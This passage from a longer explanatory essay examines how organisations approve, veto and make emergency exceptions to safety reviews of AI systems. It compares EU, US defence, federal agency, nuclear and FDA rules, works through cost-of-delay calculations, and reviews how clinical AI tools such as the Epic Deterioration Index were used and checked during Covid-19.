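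This is less demanding than requiring five signatures. One named person approves the release, and one outsider can block it. If each independently errs 20% of the time, they release a bad system 4% of the time and hold up a good one 36% of the time. Sweden's constitution of 1809 worked similarly. The king's decision was void unless a minister also signed it, and the minister was clearly responsible for it.

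For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who holds which power, along with their decision records and figures on how long building and checking take. The supervisor's power to stop a release would need a contract and eventually a law. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

### The launch poll and the production line

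In a rocket's launch poll, a controller can say "no-go" without first persuading the others. The poll requires unanimity, but it differs from the example of the five reviewers because each controller watches a different part of the rocket, so a fault may be visible to only one of them.

AI reviewers often divide the work this way too. If a biologist finds that the model gives usable instructions for a toxin, the specialists in cybersecurity and privacy may have seen nothing wrong, and under majority rule they would outvote the biologist. A veto is more valuable when reviewers have different information than when they all judge the same file.

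The poll still depends on what the controllers have heard from the people below them. It gave no protection in 1986, when engineers' doubts about the space shuttle Challenger went no higher than middle management. Toyota's andon cord addresses this problem by letting the assembly-line worker who sees a fault stop the line. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite related American rules that give offshore workers the authority to stop work and protect nuclear workers who raise safety concerns.

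Toyota can let anyone pull the cord partly because most pulls cause little disruption. A pull calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the worker and the leader can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of its section. An AI company could copy this by letting any engineer pause a system for an hour while a more senior colleague looks at the evidence. The comparison has limits, as Rosenbacke and colleagues say of all their precedents, which they offer as illustrations. Thousands of customers may be using an AI system when it is paused, whereas a half-built car can wait for the line to restart.

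### Vetoes that paralyse

A veto can do the same damage as lone action, and Bostrom and colleagues treat the two as formally the same problem. When any member of a group can spoil a plan, the most pessimistic member decides. The chance that somebody wrongly blocks a good plan therefore grows with the number of members, which is where the 67% in the bottom row of the table comes from. A rule that lets many people stop a release but nobody force one alone accepts this risk in order to avoid the risk that one person forces a bad release.

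Some vetoes also have little to do with the common good. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can each block a resolution, and in the Council's early years the Soviet Union used its veto to keep new countries from joining the UN. A reviewer at an AI company might likewise block a launch to get a bigger budget, or because approving anything feels risky.

The usual reply is to make a stop quick to impose and hard to prolong. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, a fast right of appeal, and a published record of who made each override and why. They would also record the supervisor's decisions not to act, because the power to stop a release protects nobody if supervisors are afraid to use it.

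Suppose any one of the five reviewers can hold a release for a day, after which it goes ahead unless three vote to continue the hold. If nobody changes their mind, this is majority rule with a day's delay, and it blocks 5.8% of good systems instead of 67%. It also lets through 5.8% of bad ones, so the objector has to use the day to persuade two colleagues or find better evidence. That may not be enough protection against the most serious risks, so for those a company might let the objection stand until an outsider has looked at it.

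It also helps if a refusal states what would reverse it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of decisions to publish or withhold a model's weights, recommends that a release memorandum list the groups affected, estimate each group's access with and without the release, and state what would reopen the decision, such as comparable weights appearing abroad or a large fall in the cost of running such models. A reviewer who has to write this down can't easily block a system for ever because of a vague feeling.

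The number of people with a veto matters too. Sah and Stiglitz found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the requirement should rise by less than the number of members added. When every member has a veto, each new member adds one required approval, so a company that keeps adding reviewers will eventually release almost nothing.

### People who depend on the system

The number of people a wrong stop can hurt depends partly on who orders it. A duty manager who switches off the scan-sorting software affects one hospital, but an engineer at the company that supplies it might affect a thousand, without knowing which have enough radiologists to cope without it.

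Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, proposes dividing power between the supplier of an AI system and the organisation that deploys it. The supplier sees dangers in the model earliest, so there is a good case for letting it block or reverse a release. But the deploying organisation bears the consequences, so it should normally have the final say over what the system does in its operations. Wang worries that a supplier with full control would not suffer the consequences of its decisions.

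Under that division, the hospital would decide whether to stop sorting scans by software, and the supplier would decide whether the model is safe to offer. These decisions overlap when the supplier finds a fault that affects every customer. If there is time, the supplier could return everyone to the previous version, which has already passed a review, or close the system to new customers while it warns existing ones. Either would disrupt customers less than a sudden shutdown.

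The rules for restarting need similar care. If one engineer can stop a system but five people must agree to restart it, a mistaken stop could take a week to correct. If the system had passed its review before the stop and someone has explained the false alarm, one official's approval could reasonably be enough to restart it. If the stop revealed a new danger, the old approval would be weak grounds for restarting.

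### When the AI system is the defence

The case for the rule is weakest when releasing the unreviewed system would end the emergency. In the attack on the hospital networks, a reviewer who blocks the release leaves the flaw open, and patients may die before anyone can reverse that decision. Refusing is then as irreversible as releasing, so there is no longer a general reason to make one easier than the other.

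*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study a version of this problem. An AI company decides when to give a new model to a defender and an attacker, who then race over the same software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, or compare the patched software with the old version to see what changed. In each round, both sides try to take the next step, and a better model makes success more likely.

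The attacker has the shorter path, so giving both sides the new model at the same time doesn't help the defender and can make matters worse. If the company withholds it from both, they both still have the previous model and the attacker's path is still shorter. The defender does best when the company gives it the new model early and the attacker still has the old one. In the formal model, this is also the best policy for the company, even after subtracting what it loses by delaying the public release. Landolt and colleagues give the real example of Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

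The company can give the system to the hospitals' security teams first, which weakens the objection because the reviewers don't have to choose between releasing it to everyone and leaving the hospitals undefended. The company can also withdraw access from twenty known teams far more easily than from the public, so two signatures might be enough for the limited release even if a public release needs five.

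The result depends on the company being able to keep the model away from attackers. If attackers already have something as good, withholding the new model holds back only the defenders, and the delay does more harm than the game implies. Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of what each side can do from a panel of language models, though the ranking of the policies held across the range of estimates. Their game also leaves out the possibility that an unreviewed model will damage the hospital networks it was brought in to protect.

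Even two signatures take time to collect if nobody knows who should sign. The company could decide before an attack which security teams count as defenders and which officials may give them access.

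## The case for emergency exceptions written in advance

When a company names the defenders and the officials before an attack, it has started to write an emergency exception. Supporters of such exceptions accept that one person may have to override the safety review alone, but they want the organisation to decide, before there is any time pressure, what kind of event permits an override, what the official must have reason to believe, when the override ends and who must be told about it.

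Emergency exceptions should be written in advance because people judge a rule differently once they know whom it will hurt. An executive who drafts an exception in January doesn't know whether the company will next need it to protect a hospital or want it to speed up a late product. By June she may have a launch date to meet, and a narrow exception will then seem needlessly strict. Drafting it early also settles who is in charge, so staff don't have to argue about that while the harm grows.

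For the attack on the hospital networks, the company might adopt a clause that lets the head of security give an unreviewed system to named hospital security teams if attackers are using a flaw that the system can close. Access would end after 72 hours, and the reviewers would receive all the evidence within a day. A rival's launch would not trigger the clause. Governments have written comparable clauses for AI systems, nuclear reactors and medicines, and the company could improve its own by borrowing from several of them.

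### Europe's exception for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks emergency calls or identifies people from their faces, to undergo a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses them. The assessor, often the company that made the system, checks it against the Act's requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and similar matters. Article 46 allows exceptions to this requirement.

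A market surveillance authority, a national regulator that polices products, may authorise a particular system while the assessment is still under way. The applicant must show exceptional reasons related to public security or to protecting human life and health, the environment, or key industry and infrastructure. The authorisation covers one country for a limited period, and the assessment must continue without undue delay. The regulator must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the supplier gets more time to finish the procedure but no exemption from the standard. The European Commission and the other member states then have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the authorisation unjustified, the regulator must withdraw it.

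Police and civil protection authorities may start using a system first and request authorisation during or after its use if they face an urgent and exceptional matter of public security, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results.

Suppose a river floods a town on Monday night, and the civil protection authority uses an unassessed system to rank emergency calls. It applies for authorisation on Tuesday. On Thursday the regulator refuses, because the system ranks callers with strong accents too low. The authority switches the system off and deletes the rankings, but it can't change the order in which the ambulances went out. Discarding results works better for police who have a list of possible face matches and haven't yet acted on it. Still, the duty to discard results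 removes one motive for abuse, since an agency can't keep data it obtained by breaking the rule.

The exception is narrower than it seems. The chest-scan software in the earlier example would probably fall under the separate exceptions in European medical device law, and the Act doesn't apply to purely military systems.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Those requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and emergency calls, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment didn't change the emergency exception in Article 46, which is in a different part of the AI Act and has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The exception therefore took effect sixteen months before the first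 of the requirements that it lets people meet late. Until those requirements start, the exception has little use, and nobody can judge it by its results.

The regulators' lateness shows that a written exception works only if the official it names exists and can be reached. The 2026 amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over many systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model. A developer such as OpenAI might therefore have to apply to the AI Office, although Article 46 describes an authorisation for the territory of one member state. A company should find out which office to contact before an emergency.

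### Urgent military need

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces put them into use. They check, for example, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. According to the Congressional Research Service, a working group that includes the department's lawyers and AI specialists advises them.

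In "cases of urgent military need", any of four named officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive this senior review. The official who requests the waiver therefore can't grant it, a useful check that the company's draft clause lacks. But the directive doesn't define urgent military need, set a standard of evidence or an expiry date for the waiver, or require a report. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the provision a loophole.

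The waiver covers only the senior review, so it is narrower than that criticism suggests. Separate parts of the directive still require realistic testing and a legal review. The 2012 version expressly barred waiving the legal review. The 2023 version omits that bar and leaves only the separate requirement, which makes it slightly easier to argue that the legal review can be waived.

For the most urgent cases, the directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, provided that a human operator supervises them and they attack only objects such as incoming missiles. A ship's crew with twenty seconds before impact couldn't wait for a waiver, so the department exempted the whole class in advance. An AI company could do the same for a type of tool it has already reviewed, such as software that blocks suspicious network traffic while an engineer watches. The risk is that people will stretch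 the class to fit a new product. The directive partly addresses this by requiring officials to document why a weapon belongs in an exempt class, once before development and again before use.

It is hard to tell how often anyone has used the waiver. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the department had waived it for every weapon that did. A public count of waivers would have shown which explanation was right. Congress has since required annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

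### Waivers that agencies must publish

Civilian agencies have to be more open. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-21. It requires agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems with significant consequences for people. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* lists testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight among these practices, and reports that agencies had 365 days to document compliance, a period that ended in April 2026.

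An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of the practices for a particular use. To do so, the officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of the specific system, that following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. Without a waiver, the agency must pause or stop using a system that doesn't comply, as Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains.

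For example, a veterans' hospital might already use software that warns doctors about patients at risk of suicide. If a required test will take three months, switching the software off in the meantime could lead to deaths, so a waiver would make sense. The critical operations ground for a waiver is much looser. An agency with a backlog of claims and too few staff could invoke it without any emergency, so the waiver provision in M-25-21 seems closer to a general power to depart from the rules than to an emergency clause.

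The strength of the waiver system is that outsiders can scrutinize it. Agencies must track their waivers, report them to the Office of Management and Budget and disclose them. According to Hunton, they must also publish the justification. If an agency waived the same test for a third of its systems, outsiders could ask whether the test was impractical or the agency careless. The total number of waivers is much less informative without the number of high-impact systems, because ten waivers are many for an agency with twelve such systems but few for one with a thousand.

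The official who grants the waiver may have conflicting aims. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) summarises the memorandum as an instruction to prioritise innovation and public trust while removing bureaucratic barriers, and the chief AI officer is supposed to serve all these aims. The officer needs no one else's approval, unlike the Pentagon officials who must apply to the Deputy Secretary. However, the Federation of American Scientists notes that the Biden administration's earlier memorandum, M-24-10, also had a waiver process, which suggests that two administrations with quite different views of AI regulation found one necessary.

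### Acting as if at war

In a January 2026 memorandum setting out the Pentagon's AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a body to remove bureaucratic barriers and gave it the power to waive requirements not set by statute. He asked for the latest commercial AI models to reach the department's users within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to weigh risks as though the country were at war.

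The strategy argues that moving too slowly is now more dangerous than imperfect alignment, meaning that a system doesn't quite do what its users intend. This argument has some merit. If a new model appears every four months and approval takes eight, soldiers will always work with a model that is two generations old. The delay from any single requirement may not look like an emergency, so a rule that allows waivers only in emergencies would never shorten the process. Reviewers' files also won't record the harm to soldiers whom a newer system might have protected.

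But an emergency clause depends on a distinction between emergencies and normal conditions, and an instruction to act as if at war removes it. The clause would always apply, whether the system would stop an attack tonight or merely meet a 30-day target. The argument also compares delay in general with imperfection in general, while each waiver concerns one requirement for one system. Skipping a slow approval for software that drafts supply reports would probably do little harm. The argument is much weaker for a weapon that chooses targets, because an error could kill people whom nobody meant to attack.

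Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so a power to waive non-statutory requirements could in principle extend to the senior review of autonomous weapons. An official might then waive that review without showing urgent military need. Requirements set by Congress and the law of war would still apply.

### What a reactor operator may do

American nuclear regulation has a more demanding clause that can be used within minutes. A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which limit things like temperatures, pressures and the equipment that may be out of service. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recognised that following a licence exactly might sometimes endanger people, so in 1983 it added paragraphs (x) and (y) to section 50.54 of its rules.

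Under paragraph (x), a plant may depart from its licence in an emergency when the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no action within the licence that offers adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. The plant must report a departure from its technical specifications to the Commission as soon as practical, within an hour at most, and send a written report within 60 days.

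Suppose the licence forbids opening a certain valve at high pressure, but the reactor is losing its cooling and the valve is the only obvious way to get water in. The senior operator may have it opened. She may not if a permitted pump is ready and would work as well, even if the valve is more convenient. The exception requires that no lawful alternative be "immediately apparent", so an engineer who discovers one the following week hasn't shown that she broke the rule.

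The person with this power is fairly junior compared with a Deputy Secretary or a chief executive. But she is in the control room, has trained for accidents, and holds a personal licence that the Commission can take away. The plant's owner also can't use the clause to sell more electricity, because only public health and safety can justify the departure.

The reactor clause transfers to AI with some difficulty. The senior operator is protecting people from a reactor that is already running, and the clause wouldn't let her start an unlicensed one, so it is a better model for a stop override or an urgent change to a running system than for a release. She also knows roughly what the valve will do, because engineers have studied such reactors for decades, while a new AI model may surprise even the people who trained it.

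The requirement to look for a lawful alternative does carry over, and the hospital clause should include it. Before giving anyone the unreviewed system, the head of security would have to consider whether the hospitals could disconnect the affected machines for a night, or whether an older model that has passed its review could find the same flaw. If either option would hold off the attackers, the exception wouldn't apply.

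### Hydroxychloroquine

In an emergency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, can permit a medicine, vaccine or device that hasn't completed the usual approval, or an unapproved use of an existing one. Congress created this power, called emergency use authorisation, in 2004, largely with biological attacks in mind. The FDA used it for a few AI tools in hospitals in 2020.

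The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency authorisations, and the FDA then decides on each product. The agency must find it reasonable to believe, from all the available scientific evidence, that the product may be effective against a serious or life-threatening condition. The known and potential benefits must outweigh the risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. The FDA publishes its reasons and can revoke the authorisation when these conditions no longer hold.

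In March 2020 doctors had no approved treatment for Covid-19. Hydroxychloroquine, an old drug for malaria and lupus, had worked against the virus in laboratory dishes. A small French study by Philippe Gautret and colleagues had reported good results, but it didn't assign patients at random. Its analysis left out six of the 26 treated patients, including three who had gone into intensive care and one who had died. President Trump praised the drug publicly on March 19.

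On March 28 the FDA authorised the use of hydroxychloroquine and a related drug, chloroquine, from the national stockpile. The authorisation covered hospital patients who weighed at least 50 kilograms and for whom a clinical trial wasn't available or feasible. Rick Bright, who ran the federal agency that had requested it, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had pressed for much wider access. He presented the restriction to hospital patients as a compromise.

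On April 24 the FDA warned that the drugs could cause dangerous heart rhythms. On June 5, researchers at Oxford announced the results of the RECOVERY trial, which had randomly assigned patients in British hospitals to treatments. Of 1,542 patients who received hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 who received usual care alone. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial ruled out any large benefit. The FDA revoked the authorisation on June 15, after 79 days.

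Parts of the exception worked. The public knew who had made the decision and what it covered, and the FDA reversed it ten days after the decisive result. The agency could do this without admitting that it had broken any rule, which probably made the reversal easier.

The standard of evidence was the weak point. A laboratory experiment can be enough to conclude that a drug "may be effective", especially when a president wants good news. The authorisation also did little to produce the evidence that ended it, which came from a trial in another country. Hospitals had to report serious side effects, but a report that a very ill patient died after taking a drug can't show whether the drug caused the death.

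The hospital clause has the same gap. If every hospital gets the unreviewed system at once and the attack fades on the third day, nobody will know whether the system helped. The company could give it to ten hospitals first and compare them with the next ten in line. This would delay help for some hospitals, but the delay is easier to defend if engineers can install only ten copies a night anyway.

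After the FDA revoked the authorisation, doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine to Covid patients because the agency had approved the drug years earlier for other diseases.

The FDA did better with vaccines. In October 2020, before any maker had applied for authorization, it published guidance asking for trial data with a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose. The statute still used the vague phrase "may be effective", but the guidance specified what that required for vaccines, which made it much harder for anyone to demand authorization on thinner evidence.

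### Making each renewal harder

Emergency authorisations can last a long time. In 2013 Congress removed a rule that the health secretary's declaration lapsed after a year unless renewed. The declaration for Covid medicines continued after the government ended the wider public health emergency in May 2023. Even a fixed time limit does little to end an emergency if the official it binds can extend it at will. President Carter's emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, is still in force because every president since has renewed it.

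In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, proposed a stricter kind of limit for the detention of suspects after a major terrorist attack. The president could act alone only until Congress had time to meet. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which parliament can first extend a state of emergency by a simple majority but needs 60% for each later extension.

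Legislators can act quickly right after the shock, but a minority can end the emergency more and more easily as time passes. The president knows this from the first day, and so has a reason to prepare for a return to normal rules. A fixed supermajority requirement would slow legislators at the start, when speed matters most.

A company might require three of five reviewers to approve the first extension of an emergency release, four to approve the second, and all five to approve the third. If each reviewer errs 20% of the time, as in the earlier example, very few bad systems would get past the second vote. But if the three votes were independent, a good system would pass all three only 23% of the time.

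The votes wouldn't be independent, because the same people would vote again after watching the system at work. But the low figure for good systems is a reason to run the ordinary safety review while the exception is in force, as Article 46 requires for the conformity assessment. A good system can then pass before the third vote and no longer need the exception. Otherwise, one stubborn reviewer could take a working defence away from hospitals that are still under attack.

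### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who decides | Trigger | Standard of evidence | Time limit | Report | Consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 46, authorisation before use | Market surveillance authority | Exceptional public security, health, environmental or infrastructure reasons | System meets the Act's requirements | Limited period while assessment continues | To the Commission and member states | No use before assessment |
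| Article 46, urgent use | Police or civil protection authority | Urgent security reasons or imminent threat to life or safety | Justified urgency, with the regulator's check afterwards | Request for authorisation without undue delay | As above, except sensitive police data | Stop at once and discard results |
| Directive 3000.09 | Deputy Secretary of Defense, at another official's request | Urgent military need | None stated | None stated | None in the directive | Normal senior review |
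| M-25-21 | Agency's chief AI officer | Compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Written risk assessment of the system | No fixed end | To the budget office and the public | Comply, or pause or stop use |
| Pentagon strategy of January 2026 | Barrier-removal body | No emergency needed | None stated | None stated | No public report stated | Requirement stands |
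| 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | Licensed senior operator | Immediate need to protect the public in an emergency | No adequate action within the licence immediately apparent | Only while the need lasts | To the regulator within an hour, then in writing | Stay within the licence |
| Emergency use authorisation | FDA, after the health secretary's declaration | Declared emergency or threat | Product may be effective, benefits outweigh risks, no adequate alternative | Until revocation or the end of the declaration | Public notice with reasons | No emergency use |
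| Ackerman's proposal | President briefly, then the legislature | Major terrorist attack | Legislators' judgement | About two months per vote, with rising majorities | To the legislature | Emergency powers lapse |

The reactor operator, who has the least time and the lowest rank, faces the tightest conditions for using an exception. The Deputy Secretary of Defense faces hardly any, apparently because the drafters relied on the seniority of the office. This reliance on seniority is questionable because senior officials, though they may see more of the situation, are also more exposed to political pressure and usually know less about the machine.

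Most of the rules barely penalize a decision-maker whose claim of urgency turns out to be false. An officer who grants a poor waiver under M-25-21 may be embarrassed when the agency publishes it, but the system will already have been running. Only the urgent procedure in Article 46 makes the user give up what it gained from using the system.

### Crises that nobody listed

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that no law can define in advance when an extreme emergency exists or what it will require. Somebody has to decide, and Schmitt held that this person is the real sovereign, whatever the constitution says. People who reject his politics still face this problem. A company that wrote its exceptions in 2023 might have planned for stolen weights and toxin recipes, but not for an AI system that could fix a flaw in hospital networks.

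The nuclear clause is a good answer to much of this. The Commission wrote it because a licence can't cover every accident, so it doesn't list accidents. It specifies the purpose of the departure and who must approve it, and it requires a search for a lawful alternative and a report from the plant within an hour. Nobody has to predict what will break to set these conditions. The company could likewise replace "attackers are using a flaw" in its clause with "people are already being harmed, and the harm is growing", and keep every other condition.

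In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross argues instead that an official who faces a catastrophe the law didn't foresee may have to break the law, openly admit it and let the public decide whether to forgive or punish. This keeps the ordinary rule intact, because nobody has stretched it to fit the case. The uncertainty of forgiveness also makes the official think hard before acting.

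Gross's approach suits the duty manager who switches off the chest-scan software without authority, but it works much less well for an irreversible release, because refusing to forgive the executive afterwards cannot reverse the release. The threat of punishment is also likely to deter a conscientious executive more than a reckless one.

Broad wording can create loopholes, a problem that Human Rights Watch's complaint illustrates. If the lack of a cure for a disease counts as ongoing harm, a company with a promising medical model could claim a permanent emergency. Adding adjectives to the definition of an emergency would do little to prevent this.

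Having somebody else confirm the facts would help more. The hospital clause could require the national cybersecurity agency to confirm that an attack is under way, which might take a phone call, while the head of security still decides how to respond. The company could also test a draft clause against its last ten launches, before anyone has an interest in the result. If an eager executive could have used the clause for four of them, it is too loose.

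A company could also borrow from Article 46 and make a false emergency unprofitable. If an after-the-fact review finds that the trigger wasn't met, the company would withdraw the system and give up the revenue it earned from the early release. The reviewers wouldn't have to prove that anyone had lied. In the earlier example of a $50 million gain from launching a week early, the executive would have much less reason to call a launch date an emergency. The penalty wouldn't remove all the benefit of launching early, since customers who signed up during that week might stay for years.

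## When delay costs more than the review is worth

In a real emergency, the harm grows with each day of safety review, but skipping tests makes the new system more likely to do damage of its own. An official can roughly calculate which matters more, although the result depends on numbers that nobody knows well in the first hours.

### Comparing delay with risk

Let c be the harm from each day without the system and T the number of days a full review takes, so that waiting for the review costs c × T. Let p be the chance that the system has a serious defect, s the share of such defects that the review would catch, and L the loss if a defect gets through. Releasing the system at once then costs p × s × L on average. Defects that the review would miss do the same damage either way, so they drop out of the comparison. An immediate release beats a full review only if

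p × s × L < c × T

In an invented example, each day without the system does 2 units of harm, a full review takes 10 days, the chance of a serious defect is 5%, the review catches 60% of such defects, and a defect that gets through does 1,000 units of harm. The units could be deaths or millions of dollars, as long as both sides of the comparison use the same units and count harm to everyone, including people who never bought the product. Waiting for the full review does 2 × 10 = 20 units of harm. Overriding it does an expected 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30, so the company should wait.

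A company usually has more than these two choices. Suppose a two-day fast-track review would catch 40% of defects, and the full review would catch a further 20%. The two-day delay causes a loss of 4, and missing the further 20% adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10. The total of 14 is lower than the loss from either alternative, because the first two days of testing find most of what ten days would find.

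If the company can withdraw the system fast enough to avoid 90% of the loss, L falls from 1,000 to 100 and the override becomes the cheapest choice.

| Choice | Cost without rollback | Cost if rollback avoids nine-tenths of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full ten-day review | 20 | 20 |
| Two-day review | 14 | 5 |
| Override | 30 | 3 |

With these numbers, the override beats the two-day review only if withdrawing the system avoids more than 80% of the loss. A company that notices the defect after a week, when most of the damage has happened, will avoid far less than that.

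If the company publishes the model's weights, only the first column of costs applies, because it can't withdraw or repair other people's copies. If it waits, it can still publish next week.

### When the estimates are wrong

The result is very sensitive to p, the chance of a serious defect. Without rollback, the override has the lowest expected loss if p is below 1%, the two-day review if p is between 1% and 8%, and the full review if p is higher. An executive who puts p at 0.5% will therefore override the review and expect to lose 3. If p is really 5%, the expected loss is 30, about twice that of the two-day review. People who want a launch tend to underestimate p. The two-day review is best over a wide range of p, so it is a sensible default for anyone who doesn't trust the estimate.

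The daily harm from delay, c, is just as easy to overstate. In the example, each day of delay would have to cause more than 10 units of harm, five times the original figure, before the override beat the two-day review. The harm from delay also depends on whether the system works. If there is only a one-in-four chance that it helps, a supposed benefit of 2 a day becomes an expected benefit of 0.5, so the delay from a full review causes 5 units of expected harm instead of 20. The full review is then the least harmful choice.

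Reviewers can also delay a sound system by mistake. If they wrongly flag 20% of sound systems and need ten more days to clear each one, false alarms add 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 × 2 = 3.8 to the cost of the full review. The total, 23.8, is still lower than the cost of the override. If clearing a false alarm took more than about 26 days, the override would cost less than the full review, but a two-day review with the same rate of false alarms would still cost less than either.

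### AI tools in the first months of Covid-19

Hospitals had to make this comparison in early 2020, mostly without figures. *Artificial intelligence applications used in the clinical response to COVID-19* (Mann, Berdahl and colleagues, 2022) identified 66 AI tools that doctors, hospitals and others used on patients during the pandemic. At least 43 were in use by the end of June 2020. Some checked chest scans for pneumonia, some predicted which patients would get worse, and some advised people at home whether to seek care.

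By December 2021 the FDA had given four of the 66 an emergency authorisation, under the "may be effective" standard it had applied to hydroxychloroquine. One was CLEWICU, software that predicts up to eight hours ahead which intensive-care patients will need a breathing tube or drugs to support their blood pressure. The FDA (2020) relied on a test against past patients' records and a study of how staff used the software. It waived the usual manufacturing quality rules but required the maker to report any harm it learned of, keep a list of the hospitals that had the software, and never advertise it as safe or effective. The FDA also noted that the software couldn't predict sudden events such as a clot blocking blood flow in the lungs.

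In March 2021 the FDA authorised an armband that screens people without symptoms for signs of infection. The FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* describes a study of 467 people, 69 of them infected, in which the armband flagged 98.6% of the infected people and cleared 94.5% of the rest. Even with these good results, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when few people are infected. In a school of 1,000 where five people are infected, the armband would probably find all five and wrongly flag about 55 others. The FDA did not allow its use as a diagnostic test, which limited the damage from both false alarms and missed infections.

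Most of the tools had no emergency authorisation, and for many, a hospital's own checks were the main safeguard. The best known is the Epic Deterioration Index. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had trained it before the pandemic on more than 130,000 hospital encounters. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age to score how likely a patient is to decline, and updates the score every 15 minutes.

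In April 2020 dozens of American hospitals were using the index on Covid patients, and many were still checking whether it worked for those patients, according to a STAT report summarised in KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020). Normally they would have tested it on hundreds of patients, refined it and adapted their care around it before using it. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical technology, called this "pandemic exceptionalism" in KFF Health News' *Coronavirus Tests The Value Of Artificial Intelligence In Medicine*. Epic replied that the index was meant to help clinicians, not replace their judgement.

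In March, Epic gave the hospitals a way to evaluate the index on Covid patients, and by the end of the month six organisations had results for about 3,000 patients. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI can help hospitals triage COVID19 patients*, an Epic spokesperson said the index had performed well and didn't need changing. This was close to a fast-track review, but it had a serious weakness, because the company selling the index was reporting the results and had published no research that outsiders could check.

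Stanford, by contrast, decided to evaluate the index before using it, and later reported that it wasn't using AI to manage Covid inpatients. The expected surge hadn't reached the San Francisco Bay Area, so Stanford lost little by waiting. But the shortage of patients also left it without the data it needed to finish the evaluation. In an emergency, the hospitals that can most safely wait for a review may also have the least data for one.

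NYU Langone Health, in New York, planned a four-to-six-week trial of its own similar model, in which doctors would receive alerts for a randomly chosen half of patients. A trial like this gives some patients the possible benefit immediately and measures that benefit, so the hospital would no longer have to guess c.

### What the missing checks would have found

An independent test of Epic's index on Covid patients showed that it was useful but had a serious weakness. In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) followed 392 hospital stays at one large academic centre between March and May 2020. In 103 of them, the patient needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. When a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated was compared with a randomly chosen patient who didn't, the index gave the first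 a higher score 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

At a high alarm threshold, the index flagged 14% of the patients, and about three-quarters of those did deteriorate, typically a day after the first alarm. But it flagged only 39% of the 103 patients who deteriorated, missing about 63. A nurse would have been right to hurry to the flagged patients, but relaxing about the others would have been dangerous.

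Epic's quick check got the average roughly right. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools outside tests covering more than half a million hospital encounters, and its average for the index is 79%, against 80% in Epic's own figures. But Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, found that the index separated patients poorly when judged by whole hospital stays instead of individual scores. It also did worse for patients who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. A two-day check that produces one average can easily miss both problems.

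The tools for reading chest scans had a worse record. In 2021 Roberts and colleagues reviewed published models for diagnosing Covid-19 from X-rays and CT scans and found none robust enough for routine use. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* recounts their reasons, which included small or mismatched sets of images and too little testing. A model picked from that literature was close to certain to have something wrong with it, so p was far above 5%. Most of those models never reached a patient, so the finding mainly shows the risk hospitals would have taken by installing one.

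A full review might not have caught every fault either. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that models for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays could score well by learning which collection an image came from, because researchers had often taken the infected and healthy images from different places. Some of these shortcuts also work on images from other hospitals, so a model can pass a test on outside data without recognising the disease.

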